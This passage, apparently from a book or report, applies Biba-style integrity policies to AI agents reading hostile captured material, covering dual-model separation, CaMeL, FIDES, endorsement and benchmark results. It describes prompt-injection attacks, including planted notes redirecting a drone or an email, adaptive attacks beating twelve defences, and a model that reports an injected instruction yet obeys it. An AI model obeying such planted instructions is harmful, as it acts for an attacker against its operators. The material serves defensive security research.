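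Even perfect tracing would help only when an agent's output did not depend on the low-level material it had read. An agent that read the reminder to buy bread and then updated an entry about a bridge would avoid the low label. The nomination of the farm does depend on the phone and the posts, so it would still get level 0.

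## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

When the same model reads the phone and chooses the next action, even a reminder to buy bread can lower the agent's integrity level. Two models can instead split the work, with one reading the phone at level 0 and the other choosing actions at level 2 without ever seeing the phone's contents. Both models then follow Biba's no-read-down rule, which limits what each subject may read but allows subjects to divide the work.

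### A planner and a quarantined reader

Willison (2023) proposed this arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* for an assistant that handles its owner's email. Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, calls the two models privileged and quarantined. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model, or reader, handles anything an outsider might have written and has no tools. The designer assumes the reader may go wrong at any moment.

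A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores their results and passes text to the reader. It puts what the reader writes in a variable, a named slot in memory, and gives the planner only the name. The planner can use that name in later calls without seeing the text. Willison lets the planner see the reader's output only when the reader picks from a fixed list of answers.

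The arrangement also respects Biba's rule for invocation, because the planner never receives the reader's reply. It learns only that the reader has finished.

The controller breaks the strict policy, since it handles level-0 text and also makes level-2 tool calls. This is less dangerous than letting the planner read the text, because the controller copies the text without interpreting it. The controller is also ordinary code, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a language model. Even so, Willison called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes an assistant complicated to build. A single programming mistake that leaks hostile text to the planner would also undo the protection.

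### The phone, call by call

FIDES, the Microsoft system described earlier, adds this separation to its tracking loop. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if the result would lower the planner's level, so the planner can still read vetted database entries in full. Suppose an analyst asks the agent to summarise the captured phone's contents and then mark the search as finished in the database of enemy positions.

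1. The planner calls the tool that opens the phone. The software sees that the messages are at level 0, stores them in a variable called PHONE and shows the planner only that name.
2. The planner calls the reader, passing it PHONE and a request to summarise any mention of military equipment. The software puts the messages in the reader's context, and the reader writes that there is a launcher at the farm.
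3. The software stores this text as SUMMARY, also at level 0, and tells the planner that the text is ready.
4. The planner calls the tool that writes the draft summary and gives SUMMARY as the text. The software fills in the words. A level-2 subject may write to a level-0 object, so the monitor allows the call.
5. The planner marks the search as finished in the level-1 database. It is still at level 2, because it has seen nothing from the phone.

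An agent under the low-water mark policy could not have completed the last step. The separation also limits the harm from a planted note that instructs any AI system to send the drone to an empty valley. The reader may follow the note, but it cannot control the drone. It can only write the order into SUMMARY, which the planner never receives.

### When the enemy supplies a value

The enemy can still choose what goes into the variable. Suppose the analyst tells the agent to send the drone to whatever position the phone gives for the launcher. The planner has the reader extract the grid reference, stores it as POSITION and passes POSITION to the drone tool. The decision to fly came from level 2, but the destination came from level 0. Neither model broke the no-read-down rule, yet information has moved from the phone into a level-1 tasking, which Biba's theorem rules out under the strict policy.

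Google DeepMind built CaMeL, published in 2025, to deal with this weakness. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates the weakness with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. A hostile line in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the planner will then send the document there.

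CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. A special interpreter then runs the program and records which values came from which others. Each tool has its own rule. For example, the email tool might accept a known address but ask the user about any other. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds checks on a CaMeL plan before it runs, an injection in this design can alter the value of a variable but can't give the planner instructions.

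The owners of FIDES can likewise decide whether to require trust only in the decision to make a tool call, or in its arguments too. *SPIDES* (2026), which extends the FIDES approach to agents that use a web browser, applies the stricter kind of policy to actions such as placing an order or transferring money. It refuses them if any input is untrusted, even one hidden in a variable. The strict setting would ground the drone, since the phone is the only source for the position, while the loose setting would let the enemy choose where the drone goes.

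### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Hiding the phone from the planner works only if the planner can choose its calls without knowing what the phone contains. Costa and colleagues turn this into a definition. A task t consists of a user's request, a set of tools and a set D of possible states of the data. For each state d, ⟦t⟧d is the set of action sequences that would solve the task, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

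⋂ ⟦t⟧d ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls and a final response is right whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise, it is data-dependent. In the paper's examples, a call that passes a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable holds.

One phone might contain a report of a launcher at the farm, and another only family news. The calls in the walk-through produce a correct summary of either, so "summarise this phone for the analyst" is data-independent. "Send the drone if the phone mentions a launcher" requires a flight in the first case and no flight in the second. That task is data-dependent because no single sequence of calls is right for both phones.

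*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) sets a different limit on hostile data. Its planner writes a complete program in advance, and hostile data may select among the program's branches but may not add new ones. The paper calls a task "safe" if the program can run without a language model, "safe with influence" if it needs one to interpret text along the way, and "replan-needed" if the text supplies new tasks, as when a user asks an agent to read incoming emails and complete every action item. The design can't support replan-needed tasks securely.

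The table applies both schemes to requests about the phone.

| Request | FIDES's definition | Compile-then-execute |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the phone's messages into an unverified archive | Data-independent | Safe |
| Summarise this phone for the analyst | Data-independent, with a reader | Safe with influence |
| Send the drone to the farm if the phone mentions a launcher there | Data-dependent | Safe with influence |
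| Follow up whatever the phone reveals | Data-dependent | Replan-needed |

The schemes differ on the drone because the flight and its condition can both be written in advance, but the phone's contents determine whether the condition is met.

### How much intelligence work this covers

The separation can cover most of the reading that intelligence agencies want done, but little of the work that follows. Translating, transcribing, sorting and summarising are data-independent, because a planner can apply the same calls to every file without knowing what any of them contains. These jobs take up much of the time when a single raid yields hundreds of thousands of files.

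Investigation is different, because each discovery determines the next step. Suppose the phone mentions a mechanic, a search for the mechanic turns up a garage, and satellite images of the garage show fresh tracks. A planner could pass the mechanic's name to a search tool as a variable, but only if its plan already included a search for a name. It couldn't detect that the messages stop on the day a bridge was blown up and add a step to find out why. The agent Davidovic describes, which flags threats unprompted, does this kind of investigation. Dongol's security proofs exclude agents whose model chooses every call, because such agents have no fixed plan to compare their actions against.

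However, planners can foresee more than one might expect. Military staffs already write collection plans that list the signs to look for and what to do if one appears. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried something similar with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes the whole plan beforehand, with branches for the situations that might arise, and a quarantined model reports which one has arisen. Plans for these tasks averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo's office tasks.

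Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks often depend less on data than they appear to, and report that the method keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when the system gets five attempts at each task. Within five attempts, the separated version completed 62 of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, but it completed only 31 on the first attempt. Repeated attempts do little harm on a test computer, but a drone that flies to the wrong place may alert the enemy.

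A more general plan would cover more surprises. "Send a drone to every place the phone mentions" would handle places nobody had thought of, but the enemy could then list places on the phone and send every drone in the district wherever they liked. The planner could still rule out a target nomination, so the plan would offer some protection. But the more cases the plan covered, the more control whoever wrote the phone's contents would have over the agent's behaviour.

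Costa and colleagues used their definition to sort AgentDojo's 97 tasks. About a fifth were data-dependent, roughly half needed a reader but were data-independent, and the rest needed no reader. The data-dependent share varied widely, from 5% of general office tasks and 10% of travel tasks to 43% of tasks in the chat program Slack and 44% of banking tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Acting on captured material is more like this than like ordinary office work, so the data-dependent share is probably higher than a fifth for an AI agent doing intelligence work. Seip and colleagues found the same difficulty in computer-use benchmarks, where some tasks require decisions based on untrusted content that nobody can verify.

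### The 2025 tests

To test security, Costa and colleagues paired each AgentDojo task with every attack available in the same setting. GPT-4o was both planner and reader, and the planted instructions were written as if the attacker knew the agent's tools. A basic agent with no defence carried out 152 of the injected tasks. FIDES without its policies carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable, reading the attack and acting on it. A simpler version that could never open its variables carried out none, even without policies.

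With its policies on, FIDES carried out no injected task. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues rejected after checking them by hand. For most consequential tools, the policies required the decision to call the tool to be based on trusted data, but not the arguments passed to it. In the farm example, they would have stopped data from the phone from triggering a flight, but would have let it set the destination of a flight the analyst had ordered.

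The published gains in usefulness, 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, are in percentage points and compare FIDES with a basic agent under the same policies. The averages below, across the four settings, show how far both agents fell short of an undefended agent.

| Model | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 50% |
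| o1 | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Some of the shortfall came from the models mishandling variables. On travel tasks, FIDES with GPT-4o scored 41%, against 73% for the basic agent under the same policies, partly because the planner confused variable names or made needless calls. With o1, FIDES scored 68%. The rest of the shortfall was intended, because the policies are supposed to block an agent that reads an untrusted file and then tries to make the payment the file requests.

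A planner that can't see the data may also guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, because the planner had seen only trusted data. A planner used for intelligence work could make a similar guess from the time and length of a phone call.

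CaMeL lost less, finishing 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. No injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as much text. The same paper warns that researchers had tested these defences mostly on attacks chosen before the defences existed. This matters less for CaMeL than for a filter that tries to recognise hostile wording, because CaMeL's planner never sees the untrusted text. But a determined attacker would look for mistakes in the controller or the labels, which a fixed set of attacks may not reveal.

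### Planning for fewer approvals

GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, so the percentages from 2025 are weak evidence of what a current planner could do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, also questioned the comparison behind those percentages. In practice, the owners of an agent without such a defence make it ask a person before each consequential action. A fair comparison should therefore count how often each agent has to ask.

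They let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that break the policy and so need a person's approval. For any limit k, they measure the share of tasks the agent finishes correctly with v(τ) ≤ k. At k = 0, the agent must finish the task without any approvals.

Their own agent, Prudentia, is FIDES with a planner that can see its own label and each tool's policy. The planner must explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving every action that follows, so an email with ten jobs in it requires one question instead of ten. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

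| Agent | Tasks finished with no approvals | With at most one | With any number | Approvals used on finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, asks only when a call breaks policy | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia finished as many tasks with no help as the basic agent did with unlimited help. This gain depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia finished fewer tasks with no help than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%), and it cost roughly twice as much to run.

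Kolluri and colleagues also tried WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, both of which are data-independent.

The approval counts assume a benign setting and a person who correctly approves every call in a successful run. An officer examining a prepared phone has a harder task. If the officer endorses the whole phone and misses the hidden note, the planner reads the note at level 2 and may obey it with all its tools available.

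### From research to products

The pattern has since reached software that any developer can use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced that FIDES was included as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and sends questions about them to a reader without tools. Each call is a single exchange, so the reader can't hold a longer conversation about a difficult document.

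Microsoft's undated post *Information-flow control* describes experimental labels in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI and in the server through which agents read files and bug reports on GitHub. The server marks material from public projects as untrusted and material from private projects as trusted. That is a reasonable default for a software company, but an intelligence agency that copied it would treat the captured phone's files as trusted as soon as specialists stored them on a closed network.

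*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the separation to groups of agents by adapting CaMeL to systems in which one agent passes its findings to another. Without this adaptation, an instruction planted in a database could spread from one agent to the other.

### Influence through branches and summaries

The phone's contents may still affect which actions the drone takes, even if they can't rewrite the plan. Suppose the planner writes a plan that sends the drone to the farm if the reader finds a launcher there, and otherwise has it watch a bridge. A false message on the phone would send the drone to the farm and leave the bridge unwatched. The enemy wouldn't have added a call or changed an argument, since both destinations came from the analyst. As Foerster and colleagues put it, the separation fixes which actions can occur and under what conditions, but hostile data can still determine whether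 those conditions hold.

A plan with n yes-or-no questions about the phone can have up to 2ⁿ routes, so ten questions may give whoever wrote the phone's contents a choice of 1,024. The planner wrote each route for the circumstances in which it would make sense, but an enemy who can guess the plan can try to trigger a route in the wrong circumstances.

The formal guarantee for FIDES has the same gap. Costa and colleagues prove, for secrecy, that tracking labels can prevent unwanted copying of data, but an observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. They consider a rule against this kind of influence too restrictive to be useful. Integrity has the reverse problem, because the phone can affect which tool the agent calls. Girrens and Wang's checker closes the gap, but only by refusing the flight. FIDES lowers the planner's level if the planner looks at the answer, unless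 the system's owners have decided to accept answers as short as yes or no.

A false summary doesn't require a branch. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. A note on the phone could make the reader do the same, or describe the messages as family news. The planner would put this text in the draft without seeing it, and the monitor would allow the call because level-0 text was going into a level-0 file. The officer might then never open the phone. Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that change only text as successful injections, since these neither affect the planner's choice of calls nor leak secrets, but such attacks would corrupt the text that an intelligence agency exists to produce.

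Using a separate reader for each source limits the damage one corrupted source can do. In Dongol's model of the two-model pattern, a corrupted answer can depend on everything the reader received with the question. If one reader gets the phone and both public posts, a note on the phone can distort the account of all three. With three readers, the note can distort only the account of the phone, and an officer may notice that the accounts disagree.

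The separation also tends to give the reading to the weaker model. The CaMeL paper suggests using a smaller model for the reader because extracting information should be easier than writing a plan, and Microsoft's sample code uses GPT-4o mini. That makes sense for finding Bob's address in meeting notes. But working out whether the owner of a captured phone was joking, repeating a rumour or writing for whoever would find the phone may be harder than planning the tool calls. The planner can't help because it isn't allowed to see the messages.

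## Letting the agent read and trusting it to judge the material

If judging a captured phone is harder than planning the tool calls, an agent's owners may want their best model to do both. Biba's ring policy permits this. An agent at level 2 can open the phone, decide that the launcher is real and nominate the farm, provided somebody has verified that the agent validates what it reads.

### The case for trusting the reader

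Intelligence agencies already treat their analysts this way. An analyst can read enemy letters for years without losing a security clearance, because the agency relies on the analyst's training and judgment. Biba allows for such trust in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, where he says that only some certification that a person can and will look after themselves guards against self-neglect. An agency's vetting and training serve as that certification for an analyst.

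The ring policy also allows data-dependent tasks. An agent can follow the trail from the mechanic to the garage without anyone having planned those steps. It doesn't have to reduce what it learns to a yes or no, or ask an officer to approve each discovery.

Another argument is that an agent has to read a message to detect that it is false. The other policies limit the damage a false message can do, but they can't identify it as false. A capable model with the full text of the phone and both posts, unlike a planner that sees only variable names, might notice that all three misspell the village's name in the same way, which suggests a single author.

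Biba prefers the strict policy. He compares dropping "no read down" to dropping "no write down" from a secrecy policy, which would leave owners relying on every program cleared for secrets not to leak them. An army that wouldn't rely on programs this way to protect its secrets needs a good reason to rely on an agent to keep bad material from corrupting its target list.

### Integrity levels in Windows

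Windows has used something close to the ring policy since Windows Vista, so the policy has been tried on a very large scale. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that every running program, file and other protected object has an integrity level. A program can't change an object above its own level, but it can read or run files from any lower level without its own level changing. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that Windows adds one restriction on reading upward, which stops a program from opening a more trusted running program to read its memory.

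Microsoft mainly wanted to stop downloaded code from tampering with people's files or taking over more privileged programs. It also wanted to disturb existing software as little as possible. Windows programs constantly share information, for example through copy and paste, and Microsoft warns that rigid barriers between a user's own programs could severely affect compatibility.

Microsoft rejected the low-water mark for a more technical reason. A Windows program asks for permission when it opens a file, then keeps a handle that lets it continue using the file. Suppose a trusted program holds handles to many trusted files and then opens an untrusted one. If the program's level fell, Windows would have to close those handles, which could badly disrupt the program. If Windows left them open, untrusted programs now at the same level could tamper with the program and reach the trusted files through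 it. An agent that fell to level 0 while still logged in to the drone system would be dangerous in the same way, unless the monitor checked every call.

This precedent is weaker support for a trusted agent than it first appears. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers have often taken over programs by getting them to read malformed data. The Windows design therefore assumes, but does not enforce, that a program built to handle untrusted data either runs at a low integrity level or has the data verified before use.

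Microsoft chose the low level where it expected the most hostile material. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode ran the browser with limited access, so that a malicious page that took it over could do less harm. Similarly, in an example from a Microsoft blog post, Windows saves an email attachment at low integrity, and if the user runs it, the program can read the user's documents but can't alter them. An agent that reads enemy phones at level 2 is more like a browser running with an administrator's powers.

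### What would count as verification

Biba's own operating system contained a trusted program that had to read untrusted data. The kernel, the core that enforces the access rules, takes requests from ordinary programs, and each request comes with values such as the name of a file. Biba wanted the kernel to handle them as follows:

1. It copies the values into its own protected memory, so that the caller can't change them after the check.
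2. It confirms that the caller was entitled to use whatever the values refer to.
3. It confirms that each value is one the kernel's specification allows.

The third check is possible because somebody has written down the acceptable values, and the proof that the kernel works assumes those values and no others.

Ordinary programs can be verified more thoroughly. *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani, 2008) presents a method for checking a program's text against the Windows rules. If the program passes, objects marked as trusted will never contain untrusted values, whatever untrusted code is running alongside it. Windows itself does not guarantee this.

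Neither approach works for a language model that reads a phone. Software can check that a grid reference has the right number of digits and lies inside the district, but nobody can write a specification that separates honest messages from planted ones. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, so it has no program text in which a checker could trace where the enemy's words go. A checker could examine the software around the model, but to be safe it would have to treat everything the model writes after opening the phone as untrusted, which is the low-water mark policy again.

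Biba faced a similar difficulty with hardware, which nobody had designed with proof in mind. He thought exhaustive testing might be the only feasible way to validate it. An agent that reads messages can't be tested exhaustively. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and although most are gibberish, there are far too many sensible ones to try.

Verifying a model therefore has to mean something weaker, such as showing that it has a good record in use or does well against people trying to fool it. The Army's cyber command relies on an agent's record when it loosens the limits on agents as they improve. But a good record on material that wasn't meant to deceive is little evidence of how an agent will handle a phone that an enemy has prepared. Tests against attackers are more relevant, and many now exist.

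### Twelve defences that failed

Many developers have tried to protect the model from instructions planted in what it reads. Some train it to ignore instructions in data, some mark untrusted text so that it stands out, and others add a second model to detect planted instructions. Most of these defences looked excellent when their developers tested them on fixed collections of known attacks.

In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* recounts that almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of the twelve. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including a model specially trained to resist (96%) and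 two commercial-style detectors. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

A detector can score well on benchmarks and still be weak. *Adaptive Evaluation* describes one that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, yet missed 69% of the attacks in another collection and all of them once the attacker adapted. A detector built on a language model must also read the hostile text, which may manipulate it.

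These results show that a score on old attacks can't serve as the verification the ring policy needs, because an enemy who prepares a phone for capture is almost by definition an adaptive attacker. A model-side defence that stops unskilled attackers is still useful because it reduces incidents.

### How well the models of autumn 2026 resist

Newer models resist prompt injection far better than those of a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is the usual point of comparison. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Some rivals' rates were as high as 92%.

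Anthropic published much lower figures in September 2026, in the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had chosen 1,804 attacks that worked on many models, across 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to steal or destroy data, take over a system or move money. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The success rate with fifteen attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

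The same card reports a harder test, limited to coding tasks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the newer models. The table compares the two tests. The last column shows results with added probes, software that inspects what a tool returns and flags apparent instructions before the model acts.

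| Model | Fixed attacks: success with 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6%, 4.9%, 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

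Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed attacks but was well behind Opus 5 against the trained attacker. An army that chose by the first test would have picked the model that did worse on the second. The most capable model also isn't always the most resistant. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did better than either against the trained attacker, which broke only 7 of its 40 scenarios without probes.

Anthropic says it deliberately designed the harder test to favor the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That is fair, though a hostile intelligence service has more time and money than most attackers.

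Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding test. When it operated a computer by looking at the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios within Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Reading captured phones is a different task from all of these, so none of the rates transfers directly.

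A November test by the security company PromptArmor had worse results. *FrontierBreach* puts attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts outcomes such as stolen data or ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. The rate was 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model with downloadable weights, 91.4% for Grok 4.5 and 33.3% for the newer Grok 4.7. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and built the benchmark to find ones that still work, so its rates probably overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. They may be more accurate for an enemy who also looks for attacks that still work.

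### From one attempt to thousands of documents

A rate of 0.1% sounds safe, and for one suspicious email it may be. But an enemy can plant instructions in thousands of posts, or in every message on a phone, and needs only one to work. Let p be the chance that a single planted instruction succeeds and n the number the agent reads. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

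1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the fixed-attack test, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in five of 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. At that rate, 100 planted documents would give an attacker about a 7% chance of at least one success, and 2,000 would give about a 75% chance.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the results for Opus 4.5 show how it can fail. Under independence, its 4.7% attack success rate at one attempt would imply 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Some situations probably resisted nearly every attack while others were compromised early, so further attempts added less than the formula predicts. If a captured phone is a resistant situation, 2,000 messages may be little more likely to succeed than 100. The 75% is therefore probably too high for that value of p.

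However, p is too low if the enemy adapts. The trained attacker succeeded in about 2% of attempts on Fable 5.1 even with the probes running. It broke 18 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, a measured result that doesn't depend on assuming the attempts are independent.

Failed attempts can help the defender, because the agent may report them. Suppose each planted document succeeds with probability p, makes the agent raise an alarm with probability d, and otherwise does nothing. The documents that do nothing don't affect which of the other two outcomes comes first, so the chance that a success comes before any alarm is at most

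p / (p + d)

however many documents the enemy plants. If p is 0.07% and d is 5%, an invented figure, the chance is about 1.4%. This is probably the best practical argument for letting a good model read everything.

An alarm about a planted instruction helps only if the agent then stops acting on anything from that phone, and if the model doesn't obey the instruction while reporting it. Khodayari and colleagues saw a model report an instruction and obey it anyway in a few trials. The enemy can also plant a clumsy note to set off the alarm and make the agent abandon a phone full of genuine messages. An alarm about one phone also doesn't protect the agent from instructions planted on the next.

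The same arithmetic shows how much testing the ring policy would require. Suppose the owners will accept a 1% chance that at least one of 2,000 planted documents succeeds. Then p must be no more than about one in 200,000. To be 95% confident of that, they would need about 600,000 independent test runs without a success, since the chance of seeing no successes in m runs, (1 − p)ᵐ, falls to 5% when m is roughly 3/p. Gray Swan's fixed test of Fable 5.1 had about 7,000 runs and five successes. Even 600,000 runs without a success would cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

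### Falling rates and human mistakes

Defenders of the ring policy can reply that the rates keep falling. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the rate at fifteen attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. On an earlier version of the test, it fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If this continues, planted instructions may become a minor risk with a well-chosen model.

The improvement is smaller against attackers who adapt. The trained attacker's success rate fell only from 9.70% against Fable 5 to 9.26% against Fable 5.1, and the attacker broke 31 scenarios both times. A model's score can also get worse without any change to the model. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate at fifteen attempts as 2.0%, while Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%, from a test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other details of the testing also changed, so these additions may not explain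 the whole difference. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Another reply is that people are deceived too. German intelligence officers believed the letters on the corpse, and cybersecurity professionals accepted fake threat reports written by GPT-2. Nobody demands that analysts never be fooled, so it would be unreasonable to demand it of an agent. This is a good reply for planted lies. A model that has read everything on the phone may well judge it better than a tired officer, and the injection tests don't measure this because they count only planted instructions that the model obeys.

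The reply is weaker for planted instructions, because analysts hardly ever obey them. An agency that replaces an analyst with an agent still risks believing a lie, and it also takes on the risk that the agent will follow instructions planted in the material.

Analysts have different habits and suspicions, so they are less likely to all fall for the same deception than copies of one model, which share its weaknesses. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. An enemy who can buy access to the same commercial model can also test deceptive material on it in private, which the British could not do with German intelligence before planting the false letters in Operation Mincemeat.

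An agency can limit the harm from any one analyst's mistake by having someone else approve the target nomination. It can do the same with an agent, because the ring policy keeps Biba's rule against writing up. If the agent starts at level 1, it can read the phone, follow every lead, update the database and send the drone, but the monitor will block a target nomination. Planted material could still lead the agent to send the drone to an empty valley or add a nonexistent launcher to the database of enemy positions.

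## Raising the level of information taken from hostile material

The ring policy lets an agent enter a nonexistent launcher in the database of enemy positions, while the strict policy prevents this but also keeps the agent from entering a real one. Endorsement is a compromise in which a person or a program checks one piece of low-level information and raises its level if it passes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The purpose matters because a grid reference may be reliable enough for deciding where to look but not nearly enough for deciding what to attack.

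Rewording a message doesn't verify it, and in Girrens and Wang's system a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity. Raising the level requires justification from outside the message, and a competent enemy will try to control that too.

### Certified procedures

Businesses had to solve a version of this problem before armies did. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, describes a model that separates constrained data, such as a company's accounts, from unconstrained data, such as keyboard input. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data.

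Under one rule of the Clark-Wilson integrity model, a procedure may accept unvetted input only after somebody certifies that the procedure will make only valid changes, or none, for every possible value of that input. The procedure must either turn the input into constrained data or reject it.

Suppose a clerk types in an order. The procedure looks up the customer's number, confirms that the product exists and compares the total with the customer's credit limit. If everything passes, it records the order. This keeps the accounts consistent, but the clerk can still enter an order that no customer placed. Clark and Wilson therefore also relied on separation of duty. One person orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the bill, so a false entry will eventually disagree with someone else's records.

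Karger and colleagues had complained that Biba's strict policy has no place for a program like this. Such a program would help with the captured phone, but the standard of "every possible value" is hard to meet. An engineer can certify a short program that accepts a grid reference only if it has the right number of digits and lies inside the district, but nobody can certify a language model for every message an enemy might write. So even if the model finds the grid reference, the short program must check it. That check can show only that the reference is well formed, so a false one can still pass.

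### Keeping the enemy out of the decision

Another requirement comes from research on secrecy. A program that protects secrets must sometimes release a little information, as when a login screen reveals that a password was wrong. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, studied how to stop attackers from exploiting such releases. Under the property they called robustness, an attacker who can interfere with the system should learn no more than one who can only watch it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2004) extended robustness to endorsement.

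Because the attacker wrote the value, they always have some influence on its endorsement. Seip and colleagues allow the value to affect whether it matches the expectation, but not the expectation itself or the procedure that compares the two.

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, measure the influence an attacker still has on trusted data, which they call the attacker's impact. Their framework includes checked endorsements, which raise a value's level only if it passes a test. If the owners endorse any well-formed grid reference from the phone, the enemy's impact is the power to choose any place in the district.

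Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, build endorsement into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter keeps a label on every value. It also keeps a label, pc, on the program's current position, which records how trustworthy the information was that led the program there. The endorse command takes a value and a target level. Translated into Biba's numbers, the result has the level

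il(result) = min(il(pc), target)

Suppose an analyst's level-2 request leads the program to endorse the phone's grid reference to level 1. Since min(2, 1) = 1, the drone tasking may use it. If the program reaches the endorse command only because a note on the phone describes the reference as verified, the program's position is at level 0, and min(0, 1) = 0. The command runs, but the reference stays at level 0 and the monitor blocks the flight. The same happens if a model reads the phone and then writes code containing an endorsement, because that code runs at level 0.

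This rule governs each endorsement separately, so a chain of them can defeat it. If a careless program endorses the reader's whole summary to level 2, any code the agent then writes from that summary runs at level 2, and the endorsements in that code take full effect. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a value that is already marked. They also keep the raw endorse command out of code that models write. They haven't yet defined precisely what this arrangement guarantees, but they have proved, with a computer checking each step, that endorsing a value can't leak a secret.

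An agent written in LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without attacks, it finished 75% of tasks with one model when it could endorse information and 62.5% when it couldn't. With another model, the figures were 64.6% and 54.2%. The tests used only 16 different tasks, so these differences could be due to chance.

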